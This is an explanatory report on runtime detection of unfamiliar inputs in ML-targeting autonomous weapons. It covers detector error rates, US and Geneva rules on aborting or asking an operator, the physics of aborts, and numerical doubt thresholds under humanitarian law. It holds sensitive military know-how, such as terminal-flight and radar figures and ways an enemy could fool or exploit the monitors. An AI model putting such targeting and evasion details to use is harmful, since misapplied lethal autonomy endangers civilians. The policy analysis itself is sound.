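# Detecting unfamiliar inputs at run time as a trigger for autonomous weapons to abort or ask a human

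## What an unfamiliar input is, and what a weapon could do on meeting one

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. Some designs use machine learning to recognise targets. Engineers give a model a large set of labelled images, the training data, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. A battlefield will contain objects and conditions missing from those images. Engineers call an input unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), when it differs from the training data in a way that may make the model's output unreliable. One proposed safeguard is a runtime monitor, which checks the model's inputs or outputs during operation and can stop an attack or pass the decision to a person. A state needs to know how often such a monitor fails before writing it into its weapons rules.

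A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to strike. Suppose developers trained one on aerial images of tanks, armoured personnel carriers and civilian lorries, and programmed it to attack the tanks and carriers. While it is flying over a field, its camera picks up a combine harvester of a type that does not appear in the training images.

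The munition is hypothetical, but similar confusion has occurred with a human crew. In June 2023 the Russian Ministry of Defence published gunsight video of a helicopter strike as footage of destroyed Leopard tanks. An Associated Press visual analysis, carried by the Los Angeles Times in *Russia boasted of blowing up an advanced Ukrainian tank* (2023), identified the vehicles as a crop sprayer and two combines parked in a field. Euronews (2023) reported that the vehicle the missile hit had four wheels; a Leopard 2 runs on tracks. It is not known what the crew believed at the time.

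### How a classifier arrives at an answer

The image reaches the model as a grid of numbers. Successive layers of arithmetic reduce the grid to one raw score per class, called a logit, and a last step named softmax converts the logits into figures that look like probabilities. For class *i* with logit *z*, the formula is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the harvester produces logits of 2 for tank, 4 for armoured carrier and 1 for lorry. Softmax converts these to 11%, 84% and 4%, and the munition's software outputs "armoured carrier, 84%". The percentages add up to 100%, apart from rounding, whatever the camera is pointing at, because softmax divides by the sum over the listed classes and has no term for anything else.

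The softmax formula also discards useful information, because it depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of −6, −4 and −7 give exactly the same percentages as logits of 4, 6 and 3, so an image that matches every class badly can be labelled as confidently as one that matches a class well. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of monitoring methods, describes softmax as a mere normalisation technique that often yields overconfident predictions.

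This happens because developers train most networks as if every input belonged to one of the known categories. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021) call this the closed-world assumption in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*. Adding a class named "other" helps only partly, because its training images would show only what the developers thought of collecting, and the harvester might not be included.

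### Design domain, training distribution and error

Saying that the munition is "outside its limits" over the harvester can mean that it has left its operational design domain, that it has left its training distribution, or that its output is wrong. Each of these can happen without the others.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, fixed by people in advance, under which a system is meant to work. The term comes from automated driving, and the European aviation safety agency EASA has adapted it to machine learning in aircraft, with limits on environment, geography and time of day. For the munition, the ODD might be daylight, no fog, open farmland and an altitude below 500 metres. The munition can check much of that list with a clock, a satellite receiver and an altimeter, using simple rules that engineers can verify and certify.

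Nobody writes down the training distribution, the range and frequency of inputs from which the model learned, in the same way. It depends on which images the developers managed to gather. Finally, errors depend on the particular model, so two networks trained on the same images will fail on different inputs.

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, sort possible inputs into nested regions. The outermost, W, holds everything a system could encounter in the world. C, the design domain, lies inside W, and M, the part of C that the model covers, lies inside C. M has holes, marked B, where training failed to teach the model what it should have learned. Their example is a traffic-sign detector for cars sold in Europe. A Chinese sign falls outside C. A rare European sign, present in only a few training images, falls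 inside C but may fall outside M. A sign that the model never learned because the developers tuned its settings for the best overall score falls into B.

The harvester is a similar case to the rare European sign. It stands on open farmland in daylight, so the munition passes every check on position, hour and weather and is within its design domain, but the model was not trained on any image of such a machine. A commander therefore cannot keep unfamiliar objects away from the weapon by confining it to its approved conditions, because a list of conditions cannot cover everything that may be standing in a field.

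Training data can also include examples from outside the design domain. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) compared a public set of synthetic runway images with the landing approach they wanted to train a model for. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images lay inside the design domain, and they removed the rest before training.

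A model can also be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one, as the experimental results later in this report show. An object from a class that the model lacks is a special case, because every available answer is wrong. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a frog shown to a classifier for cats and dogs. The harvester is another such object. The wrong answers still have different consequences, since the munition flies on if the model labels the harvester a lorry and attacks if the model labels it an armoured carrier.

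Other inputs are unfamiliar without belonging to a new class. Dusk, smoke or a dirty lens changes the image but not its correct label, which engineers call covariate shift. A tank lying on its side, or one under netting and branches, is a known object with unusual attributes. An enemy may also paint or modify an object so that the model gets it wrong with high confidence. Ferreira and colleagues treat these adversarial inputs as a separate threat that is likely to fool general-purpose monitors. Unfamiliar objects also vary in how closely they resemble the training classes. For a model of armoured vehicles, a harvester is near-OOD because it is large and box-shaped, while a flock of sheep is far-OOD. Hodge and colleagues list the performance gap between near-OOD and far-OOD inputs as an open problem.

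No sharp line separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, note that the field has no generally agreed definition of out-of-distribution data. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of ordinary test photographs in steps, their classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%, but nothing marked the step at which the pictures became out-of-distribution. They would judge a monitor by whether it rejects the classifier's wrong answers, which they call out-of-model-scope detection, instead of by whether it detects out-of-distribution inputs. That target is well defined and closer to what matters for a weapon, but it requires test images for which someone knows the right answer, and those are scarcest for objects nobody anticipated.

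Dario and colleagues built one monitor for each of the three conditions and tested them on images of 79 runways that were not in the model's training data. A rule-based monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the design domain. An OOD monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejected images whose values were extreme relative to the training images. A third monitor compared activity inside the network with activity recorded during correct detections. The model was wrong on 20.2% of the images. Individually, the monitors caught errors on 4.6%, 4.1% and 4.0% of all images. Together they caught errors on 9.7%, a little under half of the model's errors. The overlap was modest, so the three monitors mostly caught different errors. But they also rejected 31% of all images even though the model had handled those images correctly.

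### From camera to abort

A runtime monitor in the munition would work as follows. The camera delivers an image, and the model computes a label with its softmax figures. An OOD detector computes an unfamiliarity score, which the software compares with a threshold that engineers set before deployment. If the score is below the threshold, the label goes to the software that decides whether to attack, and if it is above, a fallback takes over.

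The score can come from several stages of processing. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) reports that EASA's guidance distinguishes monitoring of the input, the output and the "situation representation" in between, meaning the model's internal encoding of the scene. According to Ferreira and colleagues, conventional signal-processing checks on the raw image detect sensor faults and changes in light or weather well, but fall short on new classes. A harvester in good light would probably pass them. Engineers can also train a second network, an autoencoder, to compress and rebuild the training images, and flag any new image that it rebuilds badly. Ferreira and colleagues consider this more likely than the conventional checks to detect a change in what the image shows, though the second network may not have learned the same features as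 the model it monitors. Other detectors use the model's own hidden layers or final scores, and may share some of its blind spots.

The weapon could abort, ending the engagement without attacking, or it could hold fire and ask an operator to decide. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons already provides for both. Ferreira and colleagues observe that in cars, handing control to the driver can be hazardous when the situation demands a fast reaction, and an emergency stop may be unsafe on a motorway. The munition has one advantage over a car because it can keep circling. But asking an operator requires a working radio link and someone who can see more in the image than the model detected, and aborting requires somewhere harmless for an armed aircraft to go. The designers must also decide what the weapon does if no reply comes before the battery runs out.

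An alarm about an unfamiliar input does not necessarily mean danger. Hodge and colleagues warn against equating "unfamiliar" with "unsafe", since an autonomous system can meet an unknown scene and still operate safely. But the developers' evidence from before deployment covers only the intended conditions, so nobody has shown that the model works outside them.

### Counting the mistakes of a detector

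A detector's miss rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that it treats as familiar. Its false alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that it flags as unfamiliar.

Suppose engineers test the munition's detector on 20 images of vehicles from the training classes and 5 images of farm machines. The detector scores each from 0 to 100 for unfamiliarity. The familiar images score 3, 5, 8, 10, 12, 14, 15, 18, 20, 22, 25, 27, 30, 33, 36, 40, 45, 52, 61 and 74. The farm machines score 35, 48, 58, 70 and 90. The two groups overlap, so every threshold costs something:

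| Flag scores above | Familiar images flagged | False alarm rate | Farm machines missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 of 20 | 0% | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| 65 | 1 of 20 | 5% | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| 50 | 3 of 20 | 15% | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| 34 | 6 of 20 | 30% | 0 of 5 | 0% |

Moving the threshold doesn't make the detector better at telling familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones; it only reduces one kind of mistake while increasing the other. The people who set the threshold choose between a weapon that often calls off justified attacks and one that often fails to flag farm machines as unfamiliar.

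Researchers who want to compare detectors need a figure that does not depend on that choice, or that fixes it in the same way for everyone. FPR95 fixes it: set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then report the miss rate. Here that is the row for 65, and FPR95 is 60%. (The letters stand for "false positive rate", because the convention counts acceptance as the positive result. Ferreira and colleagues count the other way round and report the share caught, which would be 40%.)

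AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the example, 5 farm machines and 20 familiar images make 100 pairs. The farm machine with a score of 35 scores higher than 14 familiar images, and the other four score higher than 17, 18, 19 and 20. The farm machine therefore has the higher score in 88 of the 100 pairs, giving an AUROC of 0.88. Despite this fairly high AUROC, the detector misses three of the five farm machines at the usual threshold.

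The proportion of unfamiliar objects affects neither figure, but it does affect what share of referrals to an operator are false alarms. If 10 vehicles in every 1,000 are unfamiliar, the threshold of 65 produces about 50 false alarms and 4 correct alarms, and misses the other 6 unfamiliar vehicles. About one referral in thirteen would then involve an unfamiliar vehicle.

Engineers can estimate the false alarm rate from familiar images, which they have plenty of, provided those images resemble the ones the weapon will meet in use. But they can estimate the miss rate only on the unfamiliar images that somebody chose for the test, and Hodge and colleagues point out that results depend heavily on that choice. For example, a detector that misses 10% of sheep and sailing boats could miss a very different share of harvesters.

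### The rules on attack in international humanitarian law

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict, including whom and what a party may attack. Its main treaty rules on targeting are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions.

Under the basic rule of distinction in Article 48, parties must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A harvester is ordinarily a civilian object, but it could lose that status if soldiers use it to tow a gun.

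Article 57, on precautions, applies to the people who plan an attack or decide to launch it. They must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is a military objective. Article 57(2)(b) requires the cancellation or suspension of an attack once it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Unlike the verification clause, this one does not specify who must act.

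Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt is presumed to be a civilian. Article 52(3) sets a narrower presumption for objects. When there is doubt whether an object "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as a place of worship, a dwelling or a school, is contributing to military action, it is presumed not to be. Neither article specifies how much doubt is needed for its presumption to apply.

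Article 36 applies long before any attack. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

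## The US rule that a weapon must stop or ask, and the draft rules in Geneva

The treaty duty to cancel an attack does not specify who or what must notice that something is wrong. US policy is more specific. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, sets the conditions under which US forces may develop and use autonomous weapons. It is an internal order, so it binds only the department. It covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically, which would include the loitering munition over the harvester. It does not cover mines, unguided munitions or cyber operations.

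### The clause and its 2012 ancestor

The rule appears in a list of results that testing, training and doctrine are supposed to achieve. Under paragraph 1.2.a(1)(b), a weapon must complete its engagements within a timeframe, a geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

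The directive's first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), gave the same choice between stopping and asking, but the only constraint it named was a timeframe. A munition with a clock could comply by breaking off or calling its operator if it had found no target by a set time, such as 14:30. The 2023 version added place, environment and operations, but it neither defines environmental and operational constraints nor gives an example of either, so the list is open-ended.

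In 2012 the department wrote that testing and training would "ensure" these results, but in 2023 it wrote only that they would provide "sufficient confidence" in them. The newer wording is closer to what testing can achieve, but the directive doesn't quantify it. The directive makes one under secretary responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. The department could include a maximum miss rate for OOD detectors among these thresholds.

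The 2023 text omits a safeguard from the 2012 version, which prohibited semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from selecting new targets when communications fail. Such weapons may attack only targets a person has chosen. A lost radio link is easy to detect, so engineers could implement and test that rule with some assurance that it would work.

### What the weapon would have to detect

The stop-or-ask clause applies when the weapon cannot complete an engagement within its constraints. The weapon can react to this only through a sensor reading or a computed score, so its designers must supply a measurement for every constraint. A constraint that nothing measures will never trigger a stop. Under the directive, developers must test whether the weapon behaves as required, but the directive assumes the weapon can detect that it has reached a limit and does not specify how.

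For the munition, the constraints might look like this:

| Constraint | Means of detecting a breach | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Attack before 14:30 | Clock | Easy |
| Stay within a circle 2 km across | Satellite receiver and motion sensors | Easy, unless an enemy jams or fakes the satellite signal |
| Fly below 500 m, in daylight | Altimeter and light sensor | Easy |
| Do not attack through smoke or fog | Contrast and edge measurements on the image | Moderate |
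| Attack only vehicles of types in the training data | OOD detector | Hard |
| Do not attack with civilians close by | A second recognition model | Hard, because that model has a training distribution of its own |

It is unclear whether the stop-or-ask clause covers the last two rows. If "operational constraints" means only the limits that someone enters before launch, the munition over the harvester has breached none of them and the clause does not apply. If the term also includes the range of objects on which developers tested the model, the munition needs an OOD detector to comply.

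The narrow reading fits the text better. Three senior officials must check the same requirement before a weapon enters formal development, and the passage on that check uses "parameters" instead of "constraints", which suggests values that a person has set. The broad reading has some support in the department's ethical principles for AI. Weapons must be consistent with those principles, which call for well-defined uses, testing within those uses, and an ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences. But the principles are general, and a developer could argue that a geographic limit and an off switch satisfy them.

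The directive also requires senior officials to verify, before fielding, that the weapon has a monitoring regime to detect and address changes in "operational environment, data inputs, and use" that might lead to failures. The 2012 version had no equivalent. A change in data inputs is close to what engineers call a shift away from the training distribution, and the directive's definition of failure includes "unanticipated situations on the battlefield".

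Monitoring does not have to happen on board the weapon, though. Elsewhere the directive describes monitoring meant to show when a changed environment calls for more testing. Analysts could meet that requirement by reviewing recordings after each mission, noticing that farm machinery has started to appear, and sending the model back for retraining. This would protect harvesters on later missions, but not any that the weapon encounters before the model is retrained.

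Even this slower kind of monitoring is uncertain in practice. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials working on ten Pentagon AI projects, including tools that identify targets. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the ten officials did not know whether their systems would be continuously monitored after deployment. The sample is tiny, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The guidelines also came from a separate 2021 memo, which encourages monitoring but lacks the force of a department instruction. Still, an official who does not know whether anyone will monitor a system in use is unlikely to have specified a detector that monitors it second by second.

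### A rewrite on order and a bill in Congress

The 2023 text may soon be replaced. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the Secretary of War to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. ("Department of War" has been a secondary name for the Department of Defense since September 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).) The update was due in early September, but the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

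The memorandum contains few hints about the stop-or-ask clause. Its stated aim is faster adoption of AI, and it requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action, which is compatible with a runtime monitor. But it defines a robust system as one that maintains a level of performance under varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". The 2023 clause requires a weapon outside its constraints to stop or ask, whereas a developer who reads the new definition might try to build one that carries on. The two are compatible if stopping safely counts as performance, but the memorandum does not specify whether it does.

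Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the speed of the exercise. In a letter to the Secretary, he asked what would reduce the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). The advocacy group ARI (2026) complained to the armed services committees that the department can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress.

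Congress may remove some of that freedom through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that largely follows Coons and Reed's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), weapons would have to let operators supervise them, include a way to intervene or terminate, have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control, give controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of how they selected targets. The draft would also create a repository for data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

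Most of these provisions equip a person to stop the weapon, which works only if somebody is watching, the link works, and that person can spot the mistake. A runtime monitor would be useful when one of those conditions fails, but the summary includes no such monitor. The repository could help developers of OOD detectors, who lack test data such as records of near misses with unexpected objects.

The draft would also codify the review process of the 2023 directive. If it does so without changes, the check that a weapon is designed to stop or ask would presumably be required by statute. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly to codify the 2023 policy would effectively override the ordered rewrite if it survived the legislative process. Its survival was still in doubt on 22 October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails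 on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include robust guardrails in the bill.

### The Geneva text

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular kinds of arms. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has been drafting elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The 18 December version of the GGE's *Rolling text* (2025) records wording on which the group had provisional consensus, on the condition that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed.

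The Geneva draft's strongest provision on predictability prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects cannot be "anticipated and limited" to the extent that IHL requires in the circumstances. People must meet this duty before launch. A commander who expects the weapon to encounter unknown types of machines, but has no reliable figure for how often its detector misses them, would struggle to show that the prohibition does not apply. The draft does not require an OOD detector, but one could help a state comply, provided that someone had measured its miss rate on the right objects.

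The draft rules then list measures that states "should" take, which is weaker language. States should ensure that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. The munition can enforce the last three limits with a clock, a satellite receiver and a counter, so only the limit on target types depends on recognition.

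Such limits reduce a weapon's exposure to unfamiliar objects but do not help it detect them. If one vehicle in a hundred is of an unknown type, a munition that inspects 1,000 vehicles will meet about ten of them, while one confined to a small area with ten vehicles will probably meet none. Limits of this kind need no new technology, but the weapon could still meet an unfamiliar object, such as a harvester in the next field.

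The draft also says states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that it contains a self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation mechanism. Because of the "and/or", a state could field a munition that no one can recall, provided that it destroys itself. The text does not specify what should set the mechanism off, so a timer would be enough. A later section covers experience with such devices under older weapons law, including how often they fail.

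Under another measure in the Geneva draft, a weapon should not be able to modify its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. This could restrict the design of a monitor. An abort would not obviously breach the measure, but some engineers might want a detector that learns in flight what is normal over a given valley, so that it raises fewer false alarms. If the detector's threshold counts as a mission parameter, the draft would discourage this. There is good reason to do so, because a detector that learned to treat harvesters as normal would stop flagging them.

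Neither version of the US directive explicitly requires a weapon to detect unfamiliar conditions, and neither does the December 2025 Geneva draft. The draft's closest provision on knowing a weapon's limits would have states test the weapon and train its operators so that they understand its capabilities "in their expected use". Unfamiliar inputs are by definition poorly represented in such tests.

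The legal force of any future Geneva text is also undecided. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, covers a week-long meeting of the convention's parties in November 2026. The parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook, but the effort fell short. The convention works by consensus, so any one state can block a decision, and activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. States that want a clause on unfamiliar inputs have two more years to propose it.

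### What an abort does to a weapon in flight

A weapon in flight has mass, speed, fuel and usually a live warhead, and the result of an abort depends on how much time remains. Both the directive and the Geneva draft nevertheless treat stopping as a safe state.

The rule is easiest for a loitering munition to follow, as long as it has not begun its dive, because it can keep circling. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the operator of the Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, reportedly makes the final decision to engage or abort, although the drone could execute the whole mission itself. Operators of earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 largely piloted the munition and had to give up control only at the final dive. The article also mentions the V2U, a Russian munition that Ukrainian intelligence describes as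 autonomous and that can operate where jamming prevents radio control. A weapon cut off by jamming cannot ask an operator, so it could follow the American rule only by aborting.

A munition that breaks off an attack still carries a warhead, which has to be dealt with when the battery runs low. The munition can return to be recovered, which exposes its own crew to an armed aircraft. It can fly to a chosen spot and blow itself up, or it can land with the warhead disarmed, leaving unexploded ordnance that a farmer could find. The last two options need a place that is empty of people at that moment. Planners can pick a field beforehand, but a harvest crew may be working there by the time the munition arrives.

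A missile in its last seconds has far fewer options. Suppose one flies at 250 metres per second and can accelerate sideways at 30 metres per second squared, about three times gravity. Its camera is 1,000 pixels wide with a 20-degree field of view, and it is heading for a harvester 6 metres long. The distance it can move its point of impact in time *t* is roughly

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}at^2$$

which gives these figures:

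| Distance to harvester | Time left | Harvester's length in the image | Possible shift of impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 4 s | 17 pixels | 240 m |
| 500 m | 2 s | 34 pixels | 60 m |
| 250 m | 1 s | 68 pixels | 15 m |
| 125 m | 0.5 s | 136 pixels | 4 m |

As the missile approaches, the detector gets a better view of the harvester, but an abort can achieve less. Each time the distance halves, the harvester's image doubles in length and the possible shift falls to a quarter. At 1,000 metres the missile could still miss by a wide margin, but the harvester's image is only 17 pixels long, and a detector that flagged objects at that size might raise many false alarms.

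Steering away is also dangerous, because the missile will land somewhere nobody has checked. A shift of 60 metres could take it from the harvester to the farmhouse. Designers could instead have the missile disarm its warhead, if the fuse allows that so late in flight. A 50-kilogram missile would still strike with about 1.6 megajoules of energy, comparable to a third of a kilogram of TNT, plus any remaining fuel. People 20 metres away would be much safer than in a detonation, but disarming would do little to protect the driver. For some missiles, it may be sensible for the software to ignore new alarms within a set distance of the target.

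For a ship under attack from missiles, holding fire can be the most dangerous choice of all. A missile that skims the sea stays below the horizon until late. With standard refraction, a radar *h*₁ metres above the water can see a missile at height *h*₂ from a distance in kilometres of about

$$D = 4.12\left(\sqrt{h_1} + \sqrt{h_2}\right)$$

A ship's radar 20 metres above the sea can detect a missile flying at 5 metres from at most 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, the missile covers that distance in just over 90 seconds. If the ship's last line of defence is a gun that can hit only within 1,500 metres, the gun has 5 seconds to hit the missile.

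Suppose the missile is a new type, absent from the recognition software's training data. The OOD detector correctly flags it as unfamiliar, but if the gun aborts in response, the missile hits the ship. The same abort would save everyone on board if the unfamiliar track were an airliner with an unusual radar return, and the detector's score cannot distinguish the two cases.

The directive makes some allowance for this. Weapons that defend crewed ships or bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks" do not need the senior review that other autonomous weapons must pass, provided that an operator supervises them and they select only materiel targets (equipment, not people). The stop-or-ask clause still applies to these weapons, and the directive does not explain how a gun with 5 seconds left should obtain operator input. Its definition of supervision requires that the operator be able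 to terminate an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which addresses a gun that fires at the wrong thing but not one that wrongly holds its fire. In the second case, someone would have to order the gun to shoot, and may need more than 5 seconds to understand a situation that software had been handling.

An enemy can also exploit frequent aborts. If a munition aborts when it detects an unfamiliar vehicle, a crew can weld scrap metal to a tank until it no longer resembles the training images. The directive requires weapons to function against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", so a developer could not treat these aborts as harmless. Its definition of failure adds that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, not "never engaging targets". In the worked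 example with 25 test images, a threshold strict enough to catch every farm machine also flagged 30% of the familiar vehicles. A commander could reasonably call that a failure to meet the mission's objectives and ask for a looser threshold, and the directive sets no numerical limit that a reviewer could cite to refuse.

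## The proposal to give weapons a threshold of doubt

Neither the US directive nor the Geneva draft sets a numerical limit on how uncertain a weapon may be when it attacks. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), two lawyers at the US Naval War College, had already outlined how a weapon might use one. In *Out of the Loop*, a response to Human Rights Watch's call to ban fully autonomous weapons, they argued that software could compute doubt about a target and hold fire above a set level. They argued that this could satisfy the rule that a person of doubtful status counts as a civilian.

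### How a weapon would compute doubt

In Schmitt and Thurnher's reading of the law, some doubt is always tolerable. Doubt bars an attack only when it would make a reasonable attacker in the same or similar circumstances hesitate. That attacker weighs all the information reasonably available, the risk to friendly forces, the value of the target and the chance of another opportunity. To apply this test to a weapon, they imagine a reasonable human attacker who has all the information from the weapon's sensors and other sources. If that person would not attack, the weapon should not attack either.

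To apply a threshold of doubt, the weapon needs a numerical estimate of how likely it is that a target is lawful. The proposal suggests that algorithms could "theoretically attribute values to sensor data" and use them to compute this likelihood. It would fall if a person's size suggested a child and rise if the person were carrying or firing a weapon. The proposal describes these examples as overly simplistic and predicts that the real algorithms will be very hard to develop.

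The proposal includes no formula for doubt, but Bayes' rule is an obvious candidate. Suppose half the large vehicles in an area are armoured, so the odds that a given one is armoured are 1 to 1 before the munition collects any sensor data. In the training images, a long tube on top appears on 45% of armoured vehicles and 5% of civilian ones. Detecting a tube therefore multiplies the odds by nine, to 9 to 1, and the computed doubt is 10%.

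A combine harvester also has a long tube, which it uses to unload grain. At harvest time, tubes may be as common on the area's civilian vehicles as on the armoured ones. Seeing a tube would then not help to tell them apart, and the correct doubt would be 50%. The software would still report 10%, because its ratio came from images without harvesters. Such a calculation covers only the uncertainty its designers built in, so a weapon that encountered unfamiliar objects would also need an OOD detector.

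Schmitt and Thurnher, citing the roboticist Ronald Arkin, also mention a way to reduce doubt instead of measuring it. A machine has no need to preserve itself, so it could hold fire until something shot at it, or sacrifice itself to reveal a combatant. The munition could fly low past the harvester and detect whether anyone fired at it. This would work on both familiar and unfamiliar objects, though a disciplined tank crew might hold its fire.

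### Who sets the limit

Schmitt and Thurnher describe several ways of setting the level of doubt at which a weapon holds fire. Developers could fix it permanently, and commanders could then use the weapon only where that level was reasonable. A commander could set it before each launch and allow more doubt on a "hot" battlefield than in a quiet area. An operator could change it remotely after a report that displaced civilians had moved in. Future weapons might adjust it themselves, for instance by accepting more doubt about vehicles moving towards friendly forces.

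The last option needs careful design. A vehicle's approach is evidence that it is hostile, although harmless vehicles also approach. A combine harvester working up and down a field, for example, drives towards one side's lines half the time. An approach also makes waiting more dangerous. If the software lowers its computed doubt because attackers tend to approach, and then loosens the limit for the same reason, it counts the same evidence twice.

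A commander who can adjust the threshold also has to know what each setting does. Nobody could tell from the threshold of 65 in the earlier example that the detector missed most of the farm machines, and its miss rate may differ over another landscape. Schmitt and Thurnher require the commander to understand the values embedded in the weapon. They add that the decision to use the weapon generally becomes less reasonable the longer it flies after a person last set those values, because conditions change.

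In their account, the people who choose the limit and order the launch make the legal judgement, not the machine. The limit supplies what they call "shut-down criteria", which determine when the weapon should disengage or ask an operator. They compare these criteria to rules of engagement, which can be stricter than the law, and they expect strict settings because no person is in the loop. They therefore do not have to show that software can doubt anything, but the commander's judgement cannot be more reliable than the number it is based on.

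### From a percentage to legal doubt

Suppose the munition's model labels an object "armoured carrier" at 92% and gives the other 8% to "lorry". Assume the figure is well calibrated, so that among objects from the training classes with this score, 92% really are carriers. (The next section explains why that assumption often fails.) The legal question is whether the munition may attack this object, and the 92% answers only part of it. If lorries and unknown objects are all civilian, then

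$$P(\text{lawful}) = P(\text{known class}) \times P(\text{carrier} \mid \text{known class}) \times P(\text{lawful} \mid \text{carrier})$$

Suppose one in ten objects with this score belongs to none of the classes in the training data, and one carrier in twenty is protected because it is an ambulance or its crew is surrendering. The attack then has a 0.90 × 0.92 × 0.95, or about 79%, chance of being lawful.

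An OOD detector helps estimate only the first factor, and its raw score can be read as a probability only after someone has measured how often objects with that score turn out to be unknown. The third factor may depend on facts that no camera can record, such as who is inside the vehicle. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar objects would not flag an armoured ambulance of a familiar type.

Whether 79% is enough depends on which country's legal standard the commander applies. Sari (2026) collects these standards in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Norway requires that a target be more likely lawful than not, which 79% satisfies. France and Spain require "reasonable certainty", the United Kingdom gives the benefit of the doubt only where doubt is "substantial", and the United States asks for an honest, good-faith belief based on more than speculation. Nobody can say for certain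 whether 79% meets any of these three standards. Under an older Red Cross commentary, attackers should seek more information even when doubt is slight, but Sari reports that this standard is widely rejected as unrealistic.

Sari considers the search for one fixed threshold misconceived, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and on the risk that a mistake would pose. A simple model from decision theory shows why. If a wrongful attack does harm *H* and sparing a lawful target costs *B*, attacking is the better choice only when the probability *p* that the target is lawful satisfies

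$$p > \frac{H}{H + B}$$

When the two mistakes are equally bad, the limit is 50%, which matches Norway's wording. When a wrongful attack is four times as bad, the limit rises to 80%, and the munition in the example would have to hold fire. At nineteen times, it is 95%. The law contains no such formula, and many lawyers would object to measuring a farmer's life in the same units as a tank. But anyone who programs a numerical limit implicitly chooses such a ratio, and it would be better to choose it openly.

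### To whom must it "become apparent"?

If the detector flags the harvester while the radio link is down, the only sign of trouble is a number in the munition's memory, and nobody has noticed it. Article 57(2)(b) requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military.

On one reading, "apparent" means apparent to a person, so the alarm has no effect under this clause until it reaches someone. By itself, that reading would give a force a reason to build weapons that never report their alarms. The duty to verify targets weakens this incentive. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, attackers must collect information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. A force that could have received the alarms and chose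 not to would have trouble claiming ignorance.

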